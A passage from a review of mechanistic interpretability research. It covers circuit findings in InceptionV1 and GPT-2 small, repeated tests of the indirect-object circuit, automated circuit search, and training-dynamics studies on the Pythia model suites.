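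Predictions have improved only for small parts of the network. Voss and colleagues guessed in 2021 that the five-by-five branch of mixed4a specialised in complex geometric shapes, and the features Bozoukov later found there fit that guess. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov measured how much worse the network classifies images when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations, so we don't know how much of the network's behaviour their features capture. Building curve detectors by hand, as was done in 2021, is probably still the most demanding test that any explanation of InceptionV1 has passed.

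The evidence on whether findings and methods from InceptionV1 transfer to other networks is mixed. On the positive side, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used the same kind of tuning plot as the InceptionV1 work to identify curve detectors in vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

Newer vision networks may be harder to understand in general. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) reports experiments on 767 units, with more than 120,000 human responses. None of the nine modern vision models tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper), and the latest models seemed harder. Ease of interpretation was therefore not a good reason to abandon InceptionV1 for newer vision networks. But if InceptionV1 is unusually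 easy to interpret, researchers should expect slower progress when they apply the same methods to other networks. The experiments tested individual units, so they do not show whether features extracted by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would differ in the same way.

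## Findings from GPT-2 small, a language model of 2019

Researchers have mostly studied GPT-2 small one behaviour at a time, whereas they worked through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, starting with the first layer. They choose something GPT-2 small can do, such as completing an acronym, and look for the components responsible. Between 2022 and 2025 they published circuits for at least eight behaviours. They have also surveyed every attention head in the model and written programs that search for circuits.

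### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads (144 in total) and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 3,072 neurons that processes each position separately. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer.

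Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which every later component reads. A head reads the total in three ways: as a query (what is relevant to this position), as keys (what each position contains) and as values (what the head copies when a query and a key match). *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts these as separate inputs and puts the number of connections between components at roughly 32,000.

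### How the model compares two years

The circuit for "greater than" is one of the best explained. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 are a valid continuation. Across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

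Hanna and colleagues then made a second version of each sentence in which the start year ended in 01. A component might normally make years after 1732 more likely. Given the 1701 sentence instead, it would favour any year from 1702 onwards, and many of those are wrong for the original sentence. They fed in the altered sentence along one route through the model at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. This technique, called path patching, shows whether a component matters and which later components it acts through.

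They began at the output and worked backwards. MLP layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output. An MLP layer has no access to other positions, so another component had to supply the start year. Patching the paths into these four layers pointed to seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, including 9.1.

Researchers translated each part's output directly into scores for possible next tokens to see what it contributed. The heads attend to the start year and raise the score of the same number, such as "32" after 1732. The MLP layers do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the years above 32, while layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after it, a range that suits events such as wars. Layer 8 acts mostly through layers 9 to 11.

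The effects of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of "greater than", and most of the layer's other neurons hardly affect the task. No single neuron could do this comparison, because each one always pushes the same tokens up or down and its activity only changes how hard it pushes, whereas the cutoff between right and wrong answers moves with the start year.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the altered sentence to every connection outside it, and the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they instead altered only the circuit's inputs, the model favoured the wrong years by 36.6 points.

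The researchers couldn't fully explain how the MLP layers use the number they receive. The model's representations of different start years lie in numerical order around a curve. Removing the dimensions that carried this order made little difference to performance, although the order looks like an obvious basis for comparing years.

The circuit also works on sentences it was not derived from. On its own, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising series of numbers, it recovered only 67.8%, but 90.3% after the researchers added another MLP layer and two more heads.

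Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model wrongly predicts a later year because it uses the same circuit. But when the prompt uses "is smaller than" to compare two numbers, the model doesn't use the circuit and repeats the first number. Knowing how the circuit works is therefore not enough to predict when the model will use it.

### The catalogue of circuits

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the most widely studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the model predicts "John". The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

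*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) started from a component, attention head 10.7, instead of a behaviour. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head did except copy suppression and compared the result with deleting the head's entire direct contribution to the output. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

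The next circuit predicts the three letters of an acronym, one after another. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tested the model on 800 invented names, such as "Wreck Vibe Zipper", so that it couldn't rely on remembering familiar acronyms. Using activation patching, which replaces one component's activations at a time with those from an altered prompt, they identified a circuit of eight attention heads. Four of these, the "letter mover heads", attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it into the acronym. The model did the task at least as well as before when they replaced every other head's output with its average.

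Other researchers have found circuits for gendered pronouns (the model completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he"), for two kinds of simple logical inference, and for the model's bias towards certain positions among multiple-choice answers. The sizes of these circuits in the table come from Khadka, whose component counts can include MLP layers as well as heads.

| Behaviour | Year | Size of circuit | Method |
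|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2022 | 26 heads | Path patching |
| Greater-than | 2023 | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers | Path patching |
| Gendered pronouns | 2023 | 7 components | Manual analysis at a hackathon |
| Copy suppression | 2023 | 1 head | Ablation and analysis of weights |
| Three-letter acronyms | 2024 | 8 heads | Activation patching |
| Subject–verb agreement | 2025 | 12 to 125 heads | Patching and automatic selection |
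| Simple syllogisms | 2025 | 5 components | Manual analysis |
| Syllogisms with opposites | 2025 | 9 components | Manual analysis |
| Multiple-choice bias | 2025 | 3 components | Manual analysis |

Nobody has measured what share of the model's behaviour this list covers, but it is surely tiny. GPT-2 small predicts the next token of any English text, and most of these circuits explain only how it predicts one token in one type of sentence. Copy suppression operates across all kinds of text, but it accounts for only part of what one of the model's 144 attention heads does.

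Counting the heads that appear in some circuit would greatly overstate how well researchers understand the model, as work on subject–verb agreement shows. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, began with the simplest sentences, in which the model only had to prefer "Alice walks" to "Alice walk". A circuit of 12 heads chose the right form 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the whole model. Africa then combined plurals, negation, past tense, irregular verbs and other variations, and had a program add heads until accuracy stopped improving. The circuit grew to 125 heads but reached only 80% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model.

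By that count, one behaviour would involve 87% of the model's heads, although Africa mostly identified which heads matter rather than what they do. The circuits for plurals, negation and pronouns also performed poorly, scoring between 53% and 57%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two verb forms. Africa suspected that the search had missed heads that help only in combination, or that MLP layers did part of the computation.

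### Surveys of every attention head

Researchers can go through a model's components and ask what each does on ordinary text, instead of choosing behaviours to study one by one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for all 144 attention heads in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per layer, on the combined output of that layer's heads. Each feature had a part corresponding to each head, so they could tell which heads contributed most to it. Robert Krzyzanowski then examined the ten features most strongly linked to each head.

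All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. They checked one case, head 10.2, without using SAEs. This head seemed both to copy digits, as in a series of captions numbered "2/8" and "5/8", and to complete web addresses. Ablating it hurt performance on each task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

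A name such as "letter mover head" describes what a head does in one task, and the head probably has other jobs that nobody has studied. The estimate of 90% is rough because ten features are a small sample, and some heads may have a single job that is too abstract to recognise from ten examples.

The survey covers the heads more completely than it explains them. In the first layer, replacing the attention output with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 99% of the performance that would be lost by removing the output altogether. In the other layers, it preserved between 76% and 90%. The researchers replaced only one layer at a time, and the errors would probably add up if they replaced all twelve. Among 30 randomly chosen features per layer, they could interpret about 80% on average, but only 60% in layer 8.

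Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only what the heads write, not why they attend to one position rather than another, which depends on the queries and keys. It would also omit the 12 MLP layers and their nearly 37,000 neurons, which did the comparison in the greater-than circuit. Joseph Bloom, a co-author, had already released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, which combines the outputs of heads and MLP layers. Those SAEs provide a broader list of features but don't explain how the model's weights compute them.

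### Automatic circuit search

Finding a circuit by hand means testing many connections, so researchers soon tried to automate the search. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, a program that goes through a model's connections and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen amount. The connections that remain form the circuit. A person still has to choose the behaviour, write the example sentences and work out what the remaining components do.

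ACDC searches from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka tested whether a program could instead learn a general search method. *MechRL* trained a single small network, called a policy, to decide which connections to cut next. The policy received a reward for making the circuit smaller and a heavy penalty if faithfulness fell below a target. Its training covered 12 tasks, four variants each of indirect object identification, greater-than and completing documentation for computer code.

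Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven other behaviours. Earlier work had named 44 important components for six of these behaviours, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them. Removing the circuits destroyed the behaviours, and random circuits of the same size couldn't reproduce them.

Two things make the recovery of known components less impressive. First, the circuits may have included some of these components by chance, because they had between 480 and 1,175 connections, enough to pass through a large part of the model. The comparison with random circuits showed that the choice of connections matters, but it did not measure how many of the 44 components a random circuit would contain. Second, the list of 12 heads for subject–verb agreement came from Africa's automatic search, so in that case Khadka was comparing one algorithm with another.

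Khadka acknowledges that the policy does not beat a separate search for each behaviour. On nine of ten behaviours, ACDC found a smaller circuit that was about as faithful. A method that estimates the importance of every connection in advance needed far less computation. The policy needed about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 per behaviour, while ACDC needed between 3,400 and 20,000, but training the policy had taken about 600,000 runs. Finding its best circuits for new behaviours took about 40,000 more runs per behaviour.

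The policy could also choose only among 3,000 connections, selected beforehand by a method that needs less computation. These were too few to form a faithful circuit for induction, the completion of a repeated sequence, as when a second "Marie" leads to "Curie". In GPT-2 small, such a circuit became possible only when the candidate list grew to about 16,000 connections, half of those in the model. Poor preselection may be part of the reason, but GPT-2 may also have no small circuit for induction, one of the best-known behaviours of language models.

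These programs have made circuits much easier to find, but interpreting them still takes human effort. AI agents have begun to attempt interpretation too. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an automated reviewer rerun 30 interpretability studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. One of these was an AI agent's repeat of the acronym study. The rerun found an overlapping circuit but a main score of 0.72 instead of 0.66, because the agent had scored only some of its examples. Making studies easier to run may therefore increase the number of findings faster than the number of reliable ones.

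### New mechanisms and repeated ones

The number of findings per year has not obviously declined. The table lists one from 2022, three from 2023, one from 2024 and four from 2025, though it is incomplete and doesn't record effort. Africa and Khadka each worked alone, so the effort per circuit has probably fallen.

The later findings are mostly further examples of known mechanisms. In the acronym circuit, letter mover heads copy capital letters much as the "name mover" heads in the 2022 circuit copy names. The circuit also relies on a known type of head that copies information from the previous token. Its most surprising feature is that the letter movers seem to distinguish the first word from the third by how strongly other heads attend to the start of the text, since that attention weakens at later positions. Even this idea came from earlier work on a smaller, four-layer model.

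The survey by Kissane and colleagues also found mostly familiar types of attention head. It added a few new types, such as heads that move prepositions, and refined the account of induction heads by distinguishing two in layer 5 that had looked redundant. Head 5.5 acts after a single repeated token, while head 5.1 mostly acts only after at least two in a row.

Arguably the two most novel findings from 2023 are greater-than, in which MLP layers perform a calculation instead of passing information along, and copy suppression. Copy suppression reduced the number of known types of attention head, because McDougall and colleagues showed that the "negative name mover" heads described in one task and the "anti-induction" heads described in another do the same thing. It also partly explains self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. When a head that copies a word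 is removed, the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task.

Copy suppression is also evidence against the simplest sampling model, which predicts that later findings will concern only narrow pieces of behaviour. The mechanism operates across ordinary text, and McDougall and colleagues found it with tools that were mostly available when the 2022 circuit appeared. But they found it only about a year after that circuit, and no later finding in the table has a comparable scope.

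These studies don't establish that GPT-2 small has few kinds of mechanism left to find. Most of them looked for a small set of attention heads, so they tended to find more heads that move or copy information. The methods work worst on behaviours that depend on many components at once, or mainly on MLP layers, and those behaviours could easily involve new kinds of mechanism.

Researchers also still make wrong predictions about what whole layers of the model do. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied how it processes positive and negative sentiment by replacing activations one layer at a time in thousands of sentence pairs. As expected, the first four layers responded to individual words such as "wonderful". But the largest effects were at the two ends of the network, and most types of context, such as negation and sarcasm, involved the same last three layers. Hatua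 had predicted that the middle layers would adjust for context, with a different pattern of layers for each type. The experiment measured sentiment from the final layer, which may have exaggerated the importance of the layers just before it. Hatua did not identify the heads or neurons responsible.

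## Repeated tests of one GPT-2 explanation

An explanation published in 2022 describes the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have since retested this explanation several times. The network and the basic task have stayed the same for four years while the tests have changed, so this case shows what repeated work on a single result can yield.

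### How the circuit works

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice and output the one that is left. They proposed that the circuit's 26 heads, in seven classes, carry out this rule.

In the example, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position. Induction heads also attend from the second "John", but they get this information from "went", the word after the first "John". Previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto that word.

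At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal from the second "John" and use it to change what three later heads, called name mover heads, attend to. As a result, the name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" among the earlier names, and they copy what they attend to into the prediction.

Two negative name mover heads, including the copy suppression head 10.7, lower the score of the name they attend to. The last class is eight backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found these when they removed all three name movers at once and performance dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads had taken over the copying.

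### The original evidence

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the score gap, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The gap averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They traced the circuit backwards from the output by path patching, the technique later used on the greater-than circuit. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three different names, which have no right answer because no name is repeated.

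The evidence about individual heads was fairly strong. To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers passed names directly through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also altered the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads, which reduced the score gap by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name was.

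To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. They left the MLP layers running, although the model can't do the task without them. The circuit kept 87% of the score gap. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful, so they couldn't tell from this figure which of the two was right.

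They therefore also tested whether the circuit was complete. If a circuit contains everything that matters, removing some of its heads should do as much damage to the whole model as to the circuit. This held when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But the first paper on the circuit also reported a computer search for the worst cases, which showed that the circuit was missing something. Removing some sets of heads left the model's score gap and the circuit's as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original gap.

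The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding one raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences by trial and error.

### How often GPT-2 gets the answer right

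Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small chooses the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80%. The papers differ mainly in how they score answers. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if "Mary" scores higher than "John", even if a third word scores higher than both. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model continue the sentence and required the next word to be "Mary". In Wang and colleagues' 2022 data, the average probability of "Mary" was only 49%, with the rest going to other words.

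The measured accuracy also depends on the choice of sentences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone gives away "the keys". It failed on 19 of the other 255, an accuracy of 92.5%. They don't report what the model wrote instead of the name, but it may have been "the", since people often give the keys to the landlord or the driver.

They also looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested the model was confusing two meanings of the word. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on those sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature alone was not causing the failures.

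### Causal scrubbing

A co-author of the 2022 paper later retested the circuit by causal scrubbing, a stricter method from Redwood Research, where most of the original work was done. The 2022 test had kept or replaced whole heads, so a head in the circuit could receive useful information from another head in the circuit even by a route that the explanation didn't include. Causal scrubbing treats each route separately. It substitutes activations from a sentence with different names on every route that is irrelevant according to the explanation. If the explanation is complete, the substitutions should make no difference.

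With the MLP layers allowed on every route, as in the original paper, the model kept 50% of its score gap. A stricter version left only direct connections between heads intact inside the circuit, and the model kept an average of 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points across sentences. With 100 sentences, that average is accurate to within about 13 points, but the scrubbed model probably gave "John" the higher score in a sizeable minority of them.

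The author still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of routes for describing how the model does the task, but concluded that many other routes also matter and have no short description. The fall from 87% to 22% somewhat exaggerates the circuit's shortcomings, because substituting an activation from a particular wrong sentence does more damage than substituting an average over many. Still, it would have been wrong to take 87% to mean that the circuit explained nearly all of the behaviour.

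### Sentences that should break the rule

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rule on sentences it can't handle. In one variant, they inserted "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves no name. In another, "Mary" appeared three times. They generated 200 prompts of each type and measured the score gap for the whole model and for the circuit alone.

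| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse on the new prompts but still ranked "Mary" above the other name about 89% of the time when her name appeared twice. The circuit did better than the model, so it was not faithful to the model on these prompts.

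Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. In the original sentences, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit's only route into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". Researchers test the circuit by cutting all other routes, so it can't detect a second "Mary". It suppresses "John" as usual and gets the answer right. In the whole model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John".

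They then looked for a new circuit for each of the two variants. Both circuits used exactly the same heads as the original, and they shared 92% and 85% of its connections. Nainani and colleagues concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This seems true of the list of heads, but the three-step rule does not generalise, since the model is usually right where the rule gives no answer or the wrong one. A better account would have to explain how the model weighs one repeated name against another.

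### Different subnetworks for the same task

All of this work assumed that the circuit had one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also tried two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network's internal states perfectly in more than one place.

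A circuit that meets the usual standards perfectly may therefore not be the only explanation that does. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used a program to select a small set of connections, or edges, that could do the IOI task alone, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The resulting subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one 100% of the time. The two subnetworks shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

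The subnetworks overlapped much more when Chen and colleagues compared components instead of edges. Of the heads and MLP layers that appeared in either subnetwork, 64.2% appeared in both. However, each subnetwork used about 70% of the model's components, so a large overlap was likely anyway.

Chen and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once, but one of their results makes it doubtful that the two subnetworks are independent copies. Removing the first subnetwork reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are very important, or the rest of the damaged model overwhelms the second subnetwork.

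They also give a mathematical argument that such pairs should exist. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,158 edges from 32,500, so on a short enough list of test sentences, some different choices must have nearly the same effect on the predictions. This counting shows only that two subnetworks resemble each other. The proof assumes that they also resemble the whole model and that the effects of edges roughly add up. The second assumption is doubtful when a subnetwork leaves out 96% of the edges.

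### The three-edge subnetwork and zero ablation

Chen and colleagues looked for edges that many of their subnetworks shared and arrived at a subnetwork with only three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7 and on to the output, and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the whole model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

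Head 10.7 is a negative name mover that lowers the score of the right answer, "Mary", in the whole model, yet it produces that answer in the three-edge subnetwork. This is probably because the subnetwork gives the head no information about where to attend, so it lowers the scores of all the earlier words. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" loses more. The whole model probably does not normally do the task this way.

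Zero ablation makes the trick possible by setting the contribution of every removed edge to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value that a component may rarely or never produce, and later components may depend on that component's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. A program that searches for subnetworks under zero ablation can find ones that work only when most of the model is zeroed out.

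Other experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest how much this matters. They repeatedly ran ACDC, the automatic search described earlier, varying the order in which it considered the attention heads. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 appeared in every run. When they used activations from altered sentences instead of zeros, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. So about half of a typical circuit was stable under the second method, compared with 14% under zero ablation.

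But zero ablation doesn't explain all the disagreement. A different search method, which also used altered sentences, found circuits averaging 499 edges when they had to match the model's full set of predictions, and 226 of those edges appeared in every run. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, they averaged 320 edges, with just 35 in common. This suggests that many more circuits can produce the right name than can match GPT-2's full predictions.

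Chen and colleagues also searched for subnetworks without any of the three edges. On the full task, these subnetworks did little better than guessing. The search succeeded when they split the sentences by whether the right answer was the first or second name. But a subnetwork given only one type could succeed by always choosing the name in that position, regardless of which name is repeated. This result is therefore weak evidence that the model has other ways of doing the original task.

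### The model's mistakes

Chen and colleagues used only sentences that GPT-2 small got right, so their subnetworks never had to reproduce a mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. They generated 100,000 IOI sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name in 884 of them. They checked how often the 2022 circuit and three automatically discovered circuits made the same choice as the model.

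When averages replaced everything outside them, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The 2022 circuit matched 15.2% of the errors. Guessing at random between the two names would match half. The circuits do worse because they nearly always choose the right name, even when the model doesn't. The 2022 circuit still scored about 96% on the usual measure of faithfulness in the same test, because errors are too rare to affect an average much.

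The errors may be close calls that any small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The circuits still matched fewer of the errors. The type of ablation made more difference. With activations from altered sentences instead of averages, the 2022 circuit matched 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

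Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the 2022 circuit and added 63, counting a head separately for each position in the sentence where it acts. This more than tripled the circuit's size. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Similar additions chosen at random reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards "John" reproduced 20.4%.

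The additions also revealed part of the cause. In most of the newly reproduced errors, information about the object changed what the S-inhibition heads read, which led the name movers to copy the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information at the object's position with the information for "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of 137 cases. The three-step rule doesn't include the object. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters, and they traced these causes only for errors that the larger circuit had reproduced.

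### New knowledge or finer disputes

These tests support the view that continued study of one network still yields returns. Four years after one of the most careful studies of GPT-2 small, researchers were still correcting basic claims about which heads matter, what rule they follow and whether the circuit behaves like the model. They could have made some of these corrections much earlier. Comparing the 2022 circuit with the model's mistakes requires only the circuit, many sentences and separate counts for right and wrong answers. The comparison took four years because researchers had mostly measured average performance, not because they lacked a tool.

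The opposing view is that researchers are putting more and more effort into one toy behaviour. On the 26,000 new sentences, the larger circuit matched 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers, a net gain of 31 sentences. None of the retests explained another behaviour of GPT-2 small, so coverage of the model barely changed. It is also uncertain whether the circuit transfers to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name.

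For knowledge of GPT-2 small, the second view seems closer to the truth. Researchers learned more about their methods from the retests, and some of those lessons apply to other tasks and models. Chen and colleagues found pairs of subnetworks with little overlap for eight other tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits in larger models also tended to miss errors, although the difference often shrank when they compared equally close answers. Researchers could learn some of the same lessons from networks with planted mechanisms, where they know the right answer in advance.

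The larger circuit is still better at predicting the model's behavior. It predicts most of the model's mistakes on sentences that Zhang and colleagues had not used to build it, although those sentences came from the same templates. A harder test would be to run it on Nainani and colleagues' sentences, where the original circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the model did. If the larger circuit's preference weakened along with the model's, that would suggest the 63 additions had captured something general about how GPT-2 chooses between names.

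## Pythia and other model suites compared across training steps, seeds and sizes

Nearly all the work on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small examined a fully trained network. A model suite also includes checkpoints from earlier in training and networks that differ in only one or two respects, such as size or random seed. Researchers can therefore study when a mechanism formed and whether it would also form in another training run.

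### The design of Pythia

Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes. Biderman and colleagues trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each training step updates the weights once, using about 2.1 million tokens, and training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, before any learning, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step.

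Pythia has eight models for each version of the Pile, all trained on the same data in the same order. After 10,000 steps, the smallest and largest models have been trained on the same data, so any difference between them comes from their size or settings that depend on size. Researchers can also look up which data a model was trained on between any two checkpoints. Among the other popular suites that Biderman and colleagues surveyed, the largest number of checkpoints per model was 30.

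Each checkpoint is a frozen network, but researchers can compare successive checkpoints to see how the network changed during training. Biologists similarly work out how an organ develops by comparing embryos preserved at different ages.

### The first three studies

Biderman and colleagues began with three studies. The first tested whether models memorise text better if they read it late in training. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether it could reproduce the next 32. The memorised passages were spread evenly through the training order rather than clustered towards the end, as if each passage had the same small chance of being memorised. Developers therefore can't prevent a model from memorising private text by moving that text to the start of training. This study relied more on the record of the data order than on the checkpoints.

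The second study did need the checkpoints. Earlier work had found that models answer arithmetic and trivia questions better when the relevant numbers or names appear often in the training data. In Pythia, this relationship appeared only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The smaller models rarely answered the questions correctly, so they could hardly have shown the pattern.

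For the third study, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, using the same data but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation less often, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model began to favour the less stereotyped one. Only the pronouns had changed, so they must have caused the difference. Nobody could run this experiment on GPT-2 small, because OpenAI released neither its training data nor its checkpoints.

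### Circuits during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at every checkpoint of the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including greater-than and indirect object identification (IOI). A program estimated the importance of each connection and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

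Most models formed induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, soon after training on 2 billion tokens, or about 1,000 steps. Name mover heads appeared between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens. Each kind appeared at similar times in models of different sizes, just before or while performance on the tasks improved. This timing suggests that the heads caused the improvement.

The individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over this function, and performance on the task remained stable.

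Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the model still solved the task by the same steps. At each checkpoint after the circuit had formed, they measured the share of each step's effect that came from the expected type of head. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in which name mover and copy suppression heads act directly on the prediction. None of the shares changed sharply when heads swapped roles. Which heads make up the circuit in a finished model may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training, while the steps those heads carry out are more durable.

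The model could also use other routes and still produce these scores. The experiments used only 70 ordinary IOI sentences, which can miss the kind of failures that later tests found in the GPT-2 circuit.

### New random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Pythia originally had one run for each size and dataset, so researchers couldn't tell whether a result was typical or an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run used different starting weights and shuffled the training text differently. Including the originals, there are now ten runs at each of these sizes, or 50 in total.

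Runs with different seeds mostly reached similar accuracy but agreed much less on individual answers. On two sets of science questions, the agreement between seeds was about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same score and still differ on many questions, which limits how well an explanation of one predicts the other's answers.

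Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in error and lower final accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each run as a sequence of states, based on statistics of its weights, and found that these two runs left the usual sequence well before their accuracy fell. They could also identify the two runs using states defined on models with 31 million to 160 million parameters. But a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing. The statistical fit is also less impressive than it looks, because there were only ten runs and two of them were extreme.

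The extra seeds also help to check earlier results. Measures of gender bias varied widely between runs, and van der Wal and colleagues attributed this mainly to unreliable benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues had used one of these benchmarks in their pronoun experiment, with only one run per condition.

Seeds seem to matter less for when simple components form. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that in Pythia models with 14 million parameters, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in training for every seed.

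### Features tracked across checkpoints

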